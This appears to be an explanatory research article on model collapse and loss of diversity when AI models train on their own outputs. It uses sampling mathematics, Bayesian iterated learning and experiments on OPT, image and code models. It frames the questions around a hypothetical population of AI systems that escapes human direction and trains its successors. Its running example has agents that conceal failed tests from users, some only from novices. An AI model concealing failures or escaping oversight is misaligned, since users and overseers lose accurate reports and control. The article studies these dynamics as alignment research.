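# Homogenization and model collapse in AI lineages trained on their own outputs

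## AI lineages, self-generated training data and the question about aims

An AI lineage is a sequence of models in which each one learns at least partly from data that earlier ones produced. A generation is one round in which a model produces data and the next model trains on it. Many loose lineages already exist. The public repository Hugging Face had passed three million models by 2026, and *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) describes most models in such repositories as descendants of a few large ones, which developers trained further, imitated or averaged together.

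Humans still direct all of this by choosing the data, reading the test results and deciding which model to keep. Suppose that a population of AI systems escapes human direction and goes on building its own successors. These systems write most of the text their successors train on, keep transcripts of their own work, and judge which transcripts the successors should imitate. No human checks whether the tenth generation still has the same aims as the first.

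The aims of such a population might drift in no particular direction, collapse toward a few narrow types, or stay the same. The population might also lose variety, and it is unclear whether that loss would fix its aims or make them easier to shift. Because the scenario is hypothetical, the evidence has to come from the mathematics of repeated sampling, experiments on small models, and the methods companies use to train models today.

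### How output becomes training data

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, as Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, set out:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

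To produce text, software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Asking the same question a thousand times produces a thousand draws, mostly common answers and a few rare ones. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the texts in the training set more probable. A successor that trains on its predecessor's output learns from a finite sample of draws and has no access to the distribution behind them. Gilestro applies this idea beyond words, treating a model as a distribution over "items", where an item can be a fact, a capability or a mode of behaviour.

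Model output enters training at every stage, including pretraining, the longest, in which a model learns to predict trillions of tokens of general text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters that the chip maker NVIDIA pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA added 5.4 million court-case summaries written by a model from the Qwen3 family, large sets of synthetic questions and answers, and multiple-choice questions about moral situations with step-by-step reasoning from another Qwen3 model. The new model therefore learned to predict another model's reasoning about right and wrong before any training on how to behave as an assistant. The synthetic share of the whole pretraining mix is hard to state because NVIDIA's figure for web data, about 49 per cent of the first phase, combines filtered human pages with synthetic ones.

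After pretraining, a model is fine-tuned on examples, each a prompt with an answer to imitate. The counts are clearer here because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the complete recipe for its Olmo 3 models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report using about 2.27 million examples for the smaller of their two reasoning models. They took the prompts from existing collections, many of them public. The answers and the reasoning came from other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The team then removed answers that mentioned other model developers, along with reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values too heavily. They evidently expected the new model to pick up more than knowledge and method from the answers. In the scenario above, no human would apply such filters, though the systems might apply their own.

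Each preference pair holds two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better, and training raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. People can mark the answers, but for the Olmo 3 reasoning models, nobody compared them. Ettinger and colleagues assembled 200,000 prompts, took the preferred answers from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion, and relied on the difference in size to make the preferred answers better. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the recipe for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without visible reasoning has a further 125,000 pairs, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from those given by a pool of 23 open models.

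In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it generated itself. It attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more probable. Olmo 3's training subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, so an attempt is reinforced only if it scores above average. The grader depends on the task. For mathematics, a program compares the result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, a program runs tests. For part of the general chat, another language model judges the attempts. Any filter, grader or reward that makes the next generation more likely to learn some outputs than others counts as selection, so a lineage whose own models do the judging is selecting its own training data.

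NVIDIA's recipe comes closer to a lineage than Olmo's does. NVIDIA built the judge for chat answers from Nemotron 3 Ultra's own fine-tuned checkpoint. It also trained more than ten specialist "teacher" models. The main model, the "student", wrote text and learned to match the teachers on that text token by token. NVIDIA then trained new teachers from the improved student and repeated the step, stopping after two rounds.

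Models generated practically all of the answers in the fine-tuning and preference sets for Olmo 3's reasoning models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives no single figure for the model-generated share of its post-training data, but the answers and agent transcripts in the fine-tuning data come largely from models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and in the chat data a model also writes the user's turns. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) had already put the synthetic share of NVIDIA's fine-tuning and preference data above 98 per cent, while humans annotated roughly 20,000 items.

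These shares are easy to over-read. They count answers, and humans still wrote much of the pretraining text, many of the prompts and the rules for what to throw away. Much of the data also comes from other companies' models, so the family tree has crossing branches. A closed loop is something stricter: a lineage that receives no data from outside itself after the first generation. Xie and Hu write the training mix at round t as

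(1 − λ) × human data + λ × model output,

where λ is the synthetic share of that round. With λ at 1 in every round, the loop is closed. For a population of autonomous systems the first term needs a wider reading, since outside data includes anything the lineage did not generate: human text, but also measurements, or the results of running a program. Systems that escape human direction could still run experiments and watch them fail. Losing the humans does not by itself close the loop.

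### Collapse and homogenization

Model collapse is the loss of the original data distribution, starting with its rare parts, when models train repeatedly on model output. The standard definition has two stages and comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments made the term famous. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution, meaning its improbable events. In late collapse, the model settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance.

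Researchers use "model collapse" to mean different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions. Under one, any rise in a model's error on real data is collapse, while under another the error has to grow without limit. Some definitions concern shrinking variance, and one concerns the appearance of data that the real distribution never contained. A lineage can meet one definition but not another, so the statement that "the model collapsed" is not very informative unless the definition is given.

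A hypothetical example shows the difference between early and late model collapse. Suppose a thousand people each name a bird, and 600 say robin, 300 sparrow, 90 heron and 10 bittern. A model learns these proportions, a second model learns from the first one's answers, and so on. In early collapse, bittern would disappear after a few generations while the other answers still looked normal. In late collapse, a much later model might answer sparrow every time, or name a bird that does not exist.

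Mode collapse is the concentration of one model's outputs on a few typical answers, and it can happen within a single training run. For example, if the first model, with its proportions intact, is fine-tuned with a grader that gives higher scores to familiar birds, it may end up answering "robin" 990 times in a thousand, even though nothing has passed from one generation to another. Model collapse can leave a lineage with a mode-collapsed model at the end, but a model can also become mode-collapsed without recursive training.

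Homogenization means loss of variety, whatever the cause. It can occur within a model, as its own answers become less varied, or between models, as they become more alike. Ten models that all reproduce the proportions 600, 300, 90 and 10 each give varied answers, but there is no variety between the models. If one model only ever outputs "robin" and another only ever outputs "heron", the two differ from each other although neither varies its own answers. Both kinds of homogenization matter for a population of AI systems, since a behaviour that has disappeared from one model may survive in another.

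Similarity between models is hard to measure. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), researchers collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to the same open-ended queries and looked at the 50 most similar answers to each query. If every model had kept to its own ideas, all 50 would have come from a single model, but on average they came from about eight. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the original study used a weak baseline, because it compared its similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor and a recipe do, whoever writes them. They find that much of the measured similarity arises because the answers share a prompt, though some of it survives a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. A claim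 that models in a lineage have grown alike therefore needs a baseline of how similar answers to the same question ordinarily are.

### Wording, behaviour and aims

All of the measures so far concern outputs. An aim is what a system steers toward across situations, and the two can come apart.

Narrow output does not prove that a system's aim is narrow or has changed. A chess engine that opens every game with the same moves still aims to win, and if it starts from an unfamiliar position, it will play moves it has never played before to reach the same end. Varied output does not prove that a system has many aims either, since one that writes ten thousand advertisements, no two with a sentence in common, may have one purpose.

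Variety of wording, variety of behaviour and variety of aims are different things. Two software agents might describe their work in identical phrases but work differently, one testing each change and the other rewriting whole files. Both may be trying to produce a program that works, or one may be trying to produce a program that passes the tests. Those two aims look the same unless the tests are bad enough that a program can pass them without working.

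Suppose two chess engines play the same openings, but one aims to win and the other aims to prolong the game. A record of their openings would not distinguish them, but their play in a won endgame would. A successor trained only on the openings could end up with either aim. This is a problem for a lineage because training data records behaviour only in the situations that happened to arise, and it may not determine the aim behind that behaviour.

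Experimenters cannot observe a model's aims directly, so they measure traits, which are behavioural tendencies such as a political lean or sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). A trait that appears across many kinds of task, and persists when it puts the model at a disadvantage, is better evidence of an aim than a turn of phrase, though still imperfect.

The question about aims can be made more exact by giving each of a thousand hypothetical systems a number between 0 and 1 for how far it puts a user's approval above accuracy. A single number simplifies real aims, but it is enough for this purpose. Over the generations, the average of these numbers may move and their spread may shrink, and either change can happen without the other. If the average starts at 0.3, every system could converge on exactly 0.3, so that the population loses all its variety while its typical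 aim stays the same. The average could also rise gradually to 0.7 while the systems continue to differ as much as before.

For bell-shaped distributions a standard measure of distance makes the separation exact. If the original population has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and a later one has μ and σ, then

distance² = (μ − μ₀)² + (σ − σ₀)².

The first term is the movement of the centre, and the second is the change in spread. Schaeffer and colleagues use this split in their 2025 position paper to warn against attributing the effects of one term to the other. The same warning applies to aims, because "the population has changed" could mean that the centre has moved or that the spread has changed, and these are different reasons for concern.

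The remaining question is whether a smaller spread of aims makes those aims more rigid, meaning less likely to change under new pressures. One view is that a uniform population is stuck, because selection cannot favour some variants over others when the members barely differ. On the other hand, near-identical systems will respond to the same new pressure in nearly the same way, so they might all change at once, with no differing members to slow the shift. Much depends on whether a change of aims requires differences that already exist in the population, or whether further training can create the new aim in every member directly.

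## How sampling alone makes a lineage both drift and narrow

When nothing favours one variant over another, finite sampling causes both random drift and collapse. Each model learns from a batch of examples whose proportions differ slightly from those of the model that generated them. These chance errors shift the proportions from one generation to the next, and eventually one of them eliminates a variant, which cannot return if the lineage trains only on its own outputs.

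### Two variants and a finite sample

Imagine a lineage of software agents whose tests sometimes fail. The first agent tells the user about 70 per cent of these failures and keeps quiet about the rest. Each later model trains on 200 transcripts of failed tests, picked at random from its predecessor's output without any grading, and reproduces the proportion of disclosed failures it finds in them.

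Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write this process in one line. If n is the number of transcripts in each training sample and P(k) is the share of them in generation k that disclose the failure, then

nP(k) ~ Binomial(n, P(k − 1)).

The number of disclosing transcripts in the new sample varies like the number of heads in n flips of a coin, where the chance of heads is the old share. With 200 transcripts and an old share of 70 per cent, the count typically differs from 140 by six or seven. If it comes out at 146, the next model discloses 73 per cent of the time. The sample for the model after that is drawn at 73 per cent, so the share has no tendency to return to 70.

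Population geneticists have used the same recursion since the early 1930s. In the Wright-Fisher model, a population holds a fixed number of gene copies, and each new generation consists of random picks from the old one, with repeats allowed. Gilestro shows that the match is exact for a learner that reproduces the frequencies it observes. Population size corresponds to the size of the training sample, not the number of AI systems running, so a million agents that share one model, retrained each time on 200 transcripts, drift as fast as a population of 200.

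One variant must eventually take over. If a model discloses in all 200 sampled transcripts, every later model will always disclose. The same holds if it conceals in all 200. At any share in between, there is some chance, perhaps tiny, that all the draws come out alike, so this will eventually happen if the process runs indefinitely. In practice, the share usually drifts close to 0 or 100 per cent before reaching it.

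A behaviour's expected share in the next generation equals its share in this one, so the average across a very large number of lineages that start at 70 per cent stays at 70 per cent. Every lineage eventually ends at either 0 or 100 per cent, so 70 per cent of them must end at 100. Shumailov and colleagues state the same result for any number of variants: the chance that a lineage ends on one of them equals its probability in the original data. A behaviour that starts at 1 per cent therefore takes over about one lineage in a hundred by chance alone.

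For diversity, let H be the chance that two transcripts from the same model differ. With a 70:30 split it is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent. Now draw two transcripts from a model that has copied the proportions of its n training examples. With probability 1/n both draws correspond to the same training example, and then they match. Otherwise they correspond to two separate examples, which the previous model wrote independently, and those differ as often as that model's transcripts did. On average, then,

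H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/n)^t.

With n at 200, a lineage loses on average half a per cent of its remaining diversity per generation, so half of the original diversity is gone after about 138 generations. Individual lineages vary widely around this average. Diversity with two variants cannot exceed 50 per cent, so an average of 21 per cent means that at least 42 per cent of the lineages still hold both behaviours at that point, while others may already have lost one.

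The geneticists Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta derived formulas for how long the whole process takes, and *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2010) applied them to chains of learners. For the agents above, a lineage that ends on disclosure takes about 206 generations on average to get there. One that ends on concealment takes about 333, because it starts further from that outcome.

Suppose that ten such lineages run separately and never train on one another's transcripts. In the end about seven will always disclose and three will always conceal. "About" is doing some work here, because an exact split of seven to three comes up only 27 per cent of the time. The recursion gives the averages on the way there:

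| Generation | Chance that two transcripts from one lineage differ | Chance that two transcripts from different lineages differ | Standard deviation of disclosure rates across lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 42% | 0 points |
| 50 | 33% | 42% | 22 points |
| 138 | 21% | 42% | 32 points |
| 500 | 3% | 42% | 44 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 42% | 46 points |

Each lineage becomes more uniform as the ten move apart from one another. The diversity lost within lineages reappears as differences between them, and over a very large number of lineages the total stays the same. Whether the population as a whole becomes homogeneous therefore depends on how many separate lineages it contains, and if there is only one, any behaviour it loses is gone everywhere.

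### How long rare behaviours last

A sample of 200 is small, and the speed of drift depends heavily on sample size. Suresh and colleagues prove that a variant with starting share p₀ is still present after k generations with probability at least

1 − exp(−n p₀ g), where g lies between 1/k and 3/k.

The product n p₀ is the number of copies of a variant in the original sample, so the time it takes to lose the variant is roughly proportional to how many copies there were at the start, whatever else the sample contained. Experiments tested this on simple statistical models of word sequences built from Wikipedia text, with a million words generated per round. The proof covers only single words, but the bounds also held for models that track short runs of words.

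Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, reach nearly the same expression by another route. They treat each variant as a separate random walk that stops at zero, and obtain

chance of extinction by generation τ = exp(−2Np/τ),

where N is the sample size and p the starting share. The 2 sits inside the range of 1 to 3 that Suresh and colleagues allow. Consider again the thousand people who each named a bird, ten of whom said bittern and ninety heron. If every successor learns from a thousand answers, the bittern has an even chance of having disappeared a little before generation 30, and the heron around generation 260. With only a hundred answers per generation, the bittern is more likely than not gone by the second.

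Benati and colleagues studied how long a distribution takes to lose its first variant. Earlier exact formulas required calculations over every subset of variants, so the work doubled with each variant added. In the new formula, the chance that all variants survive is a product with one factor per variant, and the average time until the first loss grows in proportion to N. They tested it on a neural network that learned to predict sequences moving among 30 states and was then retrained each round on 100,000 samples of its own predictions. Over 100 repetitions, the first state vanished after 311 rounds on average, and the spread of waiting times closely matched the formula. The network was tiny and its data artificial, and the researchers leave large language models to later work.

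Real training sets are much larger than the ones in these examples, and at that scale sampling leaves common tendencies almost unchanged but removes rare ones quickly. If a closed loop redrew 2.27 million examples in every generation, the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, it would take roughly 1.6 million generations to lose half its diversity. A behaviour that appeared in only ten of those examples would have an even chance of vanishing within about 30 generations.

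Common aims can drift even when the training set is large, because only the examples in which two aims lead to different behaviour carry information about which one to copy. If 200 transcripts out of several million show an agent with a failed test and a chance to hide it, then n for that behaviour is closer to 200 than to several million. It is smaller still if some of those transcripts are near-copies of one another. Nobody appears to have measured this effective sample size for an aim, so it is hard to estimate even roughly how fast a real lineage drifts.

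### Patterns that freeze while still looking varied

In the binomial recursion, each transcript is an independent coin flip, so order doesn't matter. Crutchfield and Whalen replace the coin with a small machine that has memory, so its next output can depend on earlier ones. Each learner observes a string of symbols, infers the simplest machine that explains it, and uses that machine to generate the next learner's string.

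Crutchfield and Whalen give the example of a process that strictly alternates 0 and 1. Each symbol always keeps a share of one half, but a learner that infers the rule reproduces it perfectly, and so does its successor, so there is no randomness left for sampling to act on. They call this condition structural stasis. Ordinary fixation, where one symbol has replaced the other, is a special case.

Other chains started from a looser rule, which mixes 0s and 1s at random but never allows two 0s in a row. Some ended up producing only 1s, and others strictly alternated between 0 and 1. These chains stopped changing much sooner than those started from the memoryless coin, because the structure increased the variation from one generation to the next.

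An agent lineage could freeze in the same way. Suppose its models come to disclose every failure to expert users and conceal every failure from novices. This rule has no randomness in it, so resampling would pass it on unchanged. But if half the users are experts, the overall disclosure rate is 50 per cent, and someone counting transcripts would think the lineage still had plenty of variety to lose. A measurement of variety has to take account of context to show how much room for drift remains.

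### When the trait is a matter of degree

A bell curve is the natural model for traits that vary by degree, such as how far a system puts a user's approval above accuracy. Each generation has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and produces M samples. The next generation fits its own mean and standard deviation to those samples. The new mean differs from the old one by a random error with variance σ²/M. If the learner estimates the variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations by M, the new variance averages (1 − 1/M) times the old one. Dividing by M gives the curve that makes the sample most probable, which is the closest counterpart to ordinary training.

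The distance that the mean travels follows by direct calculation from the recursion; it is not a theorem from the literature. The errors in different generations are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

σ₀²/M × [1 + (1 − 1/M) + (1 − 1/M)² + …] = σ₀²/M × M = σ₀².

The mean therefore ends up at a root-mean-square distance of exactly one original standard deviation from where it began, whatever the sample size. Larger samples make each step smaller, but they also slow the loss of spread, so the lineage takes more steps before it stops.

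Most of the movement comes early, because each step has a typical size of σ/√M and σ is shrinking. With 200 samples per generation, the root-mean-square distance from the start is 0.71 original standard deviations after 138 generations and more than 0.99 after 1,000. If the trait started at 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a lineage would usually settle between 0.2 and 0.4, with every output at almost the same value. Sampling alone is very unlikely to take it to 0.7. As with the two behaviours in the table, variance between lineages grows, on average, by as much as variance within them shrinks.

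Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance of the fitted curve goes to zero with probability 1, while its expected distance from the original grows without limit. This sounds much more alarming because they use a different convention. Their learner divides by M − 1, which makes the variance estimate correct on average. The average variance across lineages therefore stays at σ₀², and the expected squared movement of the mean increases by σ₀²/M in every generation.

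Suresh and colleagues, however, use the same M − 1 convention and show that in each lineage the variance goes to zero and the mean settles at a finite value. Both results are correct, because the average distance comes to depend on fewer and fewer lineages whose spread has, by chance, become very large. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how far an ordinary lineage would move. After 1,000 generations with 200 samples each, the root-mean-square distance is about 2.2 original standard deviations under the M − 1 rule and just under 1 with M.

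For the speed at which the spread disappears, Suresh and colleagues give an upper bound that holds under either convention:

chance that σ still exceeds ε after k generations ≤ (σ₀/ε) × exp(−k/(4n − 1)),

with n again the number of samples. The time to collapse grows in proportion to n. The bound is cautious. For 200 samples it puts the spread below a tenth of its original value, with 95 per cent confidence, only by about generation 4,200, whereas the recursion with divisor M brings a typical lineage there by about generation 460.

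None of these processes has a preferred direction. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such sampling noise with selection. In its model of image generators, selection shifts the mean steadily in one direction while the variance stabilises. A lineage whose average trait kept moving in one direction for many generations would be hard to explain by sampling alone.

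### Learners with a bias of their own

Real networks add biases of their own when they copy, unlike the successors described so far. Gilestro measured how far several small networks departed from pure Wright-Fisher drift. Two that generated symbol sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data, so they lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. One that generated images concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster than drift predicts.

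A leaning of this kind, even a slight one, can change where a lineage ends up, because it acts again in every generation. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed the effect for human language, which each generation learns from the speech of the one before. Their learner starts with a prior, a probability for each possible language before it has heard anything. It hears some data and updates by Bayes' rule:

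P(language | data) ∝ P(data | language) × P(language).

Each learner picks a language at random according to its posterior and speaks it, which supplies the data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish prove that, as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability, whatever language the first speaker used.

The core of the proof is that once a chain has reached the prior, it stays there. If the speaker's language is a random draw from the prior, the listener's posterior gives the correct probability of each language after hearing the data. Averaged over all the data the speaker might have produced, a language drawn from that posterior therefore also follows the prior. A chain that starts elsewhere converges to the prior because the original data entered only once, while the prior enters at every step.

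Several conditions have to hold. Every learner must have the same prior and the same way of learning. It must know how speakers turn a language into data, including how often they make mistakes. It must draw its language at random from the posterior rather than take the most probable one. And at most one language can be a trap, meaning that once a learner adopts it, no later learner ever leaves it. The neutral agents in the earlier example break this last condition, since both "always disclose" and "always conceal" are traps. Early luck therefore affects their lineages permanently, whereas its effect fades in a Bayesian chain.

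Griffiths and Kalish work through a small case that shows how quickly the starting language stops mattering. Two languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, and the prior gives the first language a probability of 60 per cent. Each learner hears a single utterance. By their formula, after five rounds of transmission, a chain that began with the first language has a 60.4 per cent chance of still speaking it, and a chain that began with the second has a 59.4 per cent chance of speaking the first. Both chains continue to change language from time to time, and over a long run each spends about 60 per cent of its generations on the first.

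If learners instead always choose the most probable language, the first language in the same example takes up about 95 per cent of generations in the long run, although the prior gave it only 60. The figure would be the same for any prior between 50 and 95 per cent, because it depends only on the overlap between the languages and the rate of mistakes. Always choosing the most probable language may be closer to AI training, since Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, as a search for the most probable hypothesis. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a method for testing whether language models decide at random or deterministically.

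There is some evidence that real learners converge this way. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had people learn a relation between two quantities from the answers of earlier participants. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that these chains of learners converged on a rising straight-line relation within one to four generations, whatever relation they started from.

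Guo and colleagues looked for the same thing in two language models with seven billion parameters each, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them, so every learner had the same initial biases. They scored how consistently the models expressed similar meanings in similar sentence structures. When the first generation was trained on ordinary text, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When it was trained on perfectly regular artificial text, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The scores ended close together despite the very different starting texts, as convergence on a shared bias would predict. But ten generations are few, the score was still changing, and it measures only grammar. Guo and colleagues call the link to Bayesian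 learning a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

A population that built its own successors might not satisfy the conditions either. If each model continued training from its predecessor's weights instead of a common base, it would inherit its predecessor's leanings, which could change over time. The leanings could also change if the systems redesigned their training method every few generations. If the base model and method stay the same, the lineage's original aims may matter less in the long run than whatever is easiest to learn with that method, even if nobody intended that result.

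### What it assumes to treat an aim as a variant

This mathematics concerns things learners can count or measure in their data. Applying it to aims requires several further assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

The two-variant chain assumes that the variants are distinct. "Approval above accuracy" may shade into "accuracy above approval" with no boundary between them, in which case the bell curve is the better model. Dividing a continuum into categories is sometimes harmless. *Q&A: What is human language, when did it evolve and why should we care?* notes that speech sounds vary continuously, although linguists usefully represent them as a small set of distinct units. But speakers themselves also treat those units as distinct, and it is unclear whether models sort aims into kinds in any comparable way.

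Fixation is also less final when the boundary of a category is arbitrary. The models in a lineage may all count as "honest" and still vary a good deal within that label, and that variation can keep drifting.

A more serious assumption is that a successor copies the aim along with the behaviour. *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use* models how meanings and habits of speech evolve together when learners observe what a speaker does and have to infer the hidden type that most likely produced it. A successor faces the same problem with the two chess engines that have the same openings but different aims.

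In the two-language example, an utterance that fits both languages equally well leaves the learner's posterior identical to its prior. Similarly, if two aims lead to the same behaviour in 95 per cent of situations and the successor sees a single transcript, it will nearly always fall back on its prior, and the predecessor's aim is practically lost in one generation. Given a few hundred transcripts, ten or more would probably separate the aims, and the successor could usually tell which one it was learning from. How faithfully an aim is passed down and how fast the lineage drifts therefore depend on how many situations in the training data separate the aims.

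The two kinds of model also differ on what a successor can learn. In the Wright-Fisher chain, a successor reproduces a mixture, so it discloses 70 per cent of the time if 70 per cent of its examples did. In the model of Griffiths and Kalish, it adopts a single hypothesis. A mixture is a reasonable description of a behavioural tendency, but it is odd to say that a system aims at honesty in 70 per cent of its transcripts and at deceit in the rest. Such a system more likely has some other aim that calls for honesty in some circumstances and not in others. A measurement of traits could therefore record two variants drifting against each other when the system's aim has stayed the same and the situations it meets have changed.

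The drift calculations also assume neutrality, meaning that neither behaviour affects how many transcripts a system produces or which of them reach the next training set. A trivial behaviour, like a preference between two synonyms, can be neutral. A system's aims are less likely to be neutral, because they influence what it works on, how much it writes, and what it would keep if it had a say in its successor's training data.

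## Model collapse in trained networks and the dispute over how general it is

Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three kinds of error. Statistical approximation error is their term for sampling loss, which would disappear if every generation had unlimited data. Functional expressivity error arises when a network cannot represent the distribution it is learning, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data. The Wright-Fisher recursion covers only the sampling error, so measuring how much the other two matter in real networks requires experiments.

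### The founding experiments

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the model each block and had it generate the next 64. The continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on for nine generations. They repeated each chain of models five times.

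Shumailov and colleagues mainly measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A model with a perplexity of 34 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 34 candidates. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. In chains that kept none of the original data, later models did worse. Schaeffer and colleagues, going by an earlier version of the study, say perplexity rose, fell slightly and settled 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation. However, those chains trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained text was not the only difference.

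Later models wrote more of the text that the first model was already likely to produce, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, but by the ninth generation the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition did not help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

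Two details limit what this experiment shows about sampling loss. The models generated text with beam search rather than random sampling. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one it finds, which narrows the output before any training takes place. The paper's description also suggests that every generation received blocks of the original articles as prompts. If so, human text entered the loop even in the chains that kept no original data.

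The other founding study, *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), compared three kinds of training loop for image models. In the fully synthetic loop, each model after the first trains only on images from earlier models. The synthetic augmentation loop adds the same set of real images in every generation, and the fresh data loop adds new real images each time.

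The researchers trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of faces and a diffusion model on handwritten digits. They measured quality by how many generated images looked like real ones, and variety by how much of the range of real images the generator covered. In the fully synthetic loop, both fell. Faint cross-hatching in the first generation's faces became more visible with each generation, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. When the models also trained on a fixed set of real images, the same decline happened more slowly. With enough fresh real images, the decline stopped at a level that did not depend on how good the first model had been.

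People who use image generators usually choose the outputs that look best. Alemohammad and colleagues imitated this with a setting, λ, where 1 means unbiased sampling and lower values keep outputs closer to the typical case. In the digit experiment, a λ of 0.8 kept the digits realistic for ten generations but made them lose variety faster than unbiased sampling did. By the tenth generation, there was practically only one version of each digit.

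The bell-curve version of this loop bears directly on whether lost variety holds a trait in place. Each generation samples with variance λσ² where honest sampling would have σ², so after t generations the average variance is λ^t × σ₀². At a λ of 0.7 it halves in about two generations regardless of sample size, whereas sampling alone with 200 examples takes about 138. The mean can travel only while there is some spread left. Adding up its steps by direct calculation from the recursion gives

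expected squared movement of the mean = (σ₀²/M) × λ/(1 − λ),

where M is the number of samples per generation. With 200 samples and a λ of 0.7, the mean typically ends about a ninth of an original standard deviation from where it began. Under honest sampling, with a learner that divides by M, it ends a full standard deviation away. In this simple case a lineage that narrows quickly really does stay close to its original average. The result depends on the bell curve being symmetrical, so that its typical value and its average coincide.

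### Later tests

Gilestro repeated the closed loop with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from it. The data were handwritten digits of thirty kinds (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), some of them rare. In each generation, a fresh copy of the network trained on images the previous copy had generated. After fifteen generations, a separate classifier detected only one kind, a blurred shape. Adding about 10 per cent real digits per generation preserved all thirty kinds.

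Code is a stricter test than images because one wrong character can stop a program from running. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) put four code models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, through five rounds of fine-tuning, each on 5,000 programs that the current model had written. Without any review of the programs, the share of answers that passed the tests in HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, fell from 37 to 4 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder and from 29 to 13 per cent for Code Llama. For the other two models, it fell from 27 to 10 per cent and from 17 to 7 per cent.

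For Qwen2.5-Coder, discarding programs that did not compile raised the share of fifth-round training programs that ran properly from 33 to 90 per cent, but the model still ended at 10 per cent on HumanEval+. None of the reported filters kept any of the four models at its starting HumanEval+ score.

These figures compare each model with itself before any fine-tuning. Long training on a small, narrow dataset can damage a model even when people wrote the data, so recursion may not account for the whole decline. The study measures competence rather than aims. Without human oversight, a lineage could still detect that its programs had stopped running, but a change in its aims might not cause any error it could notice.

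### Networks that smooth and networks that sharpen

Gilestro found that the image network lost variety faster than Wright-Fisher drift predicts, which he calls sharpening, and that the sequence generators lost it more slowly, which he calls smoothing.

Smoothing comes from generalisation. A learner that only counts frequencies assigns zero probability to anything missing from its sample. A language network assigns every possible token at least a little probability, and because it uses the same weights for many different examples, what it learns from one affects its predictions for others. Smoothing therefore preserves some rare variants and introduces spurious ones. In the bird survey, a network that never saw "bittern" in its training data might still produce the word occasionally, but it might also produce names of birds that do not exist.

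Smoothing also makes collapse harder to measure. A smoothing network can look healthy if we count only the kinds that survive, even when it produces them in the wrong proportions. Gilestro therefore measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is large when the model assigns little probability to things that are common in the real data.

Sharpening has several possible causes. An autoencoder must compress each image into a short code, and dropping details that few images share adds little to its error. In text generation, beam search can cause sharpening, and so can a low temperature, which shifts probability towards the tokens that are already most likely.

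Gilestro reproduced both departures by adding one adjustable step to the Wright-Fisher model. The step uses a small mutation rate towards a prior to produce smoothing and a temperature to produce sharpening. It also shows how these biases would affect the agents that disclose 70 per cent of their failed tests, even with samples too large for chance to matter.

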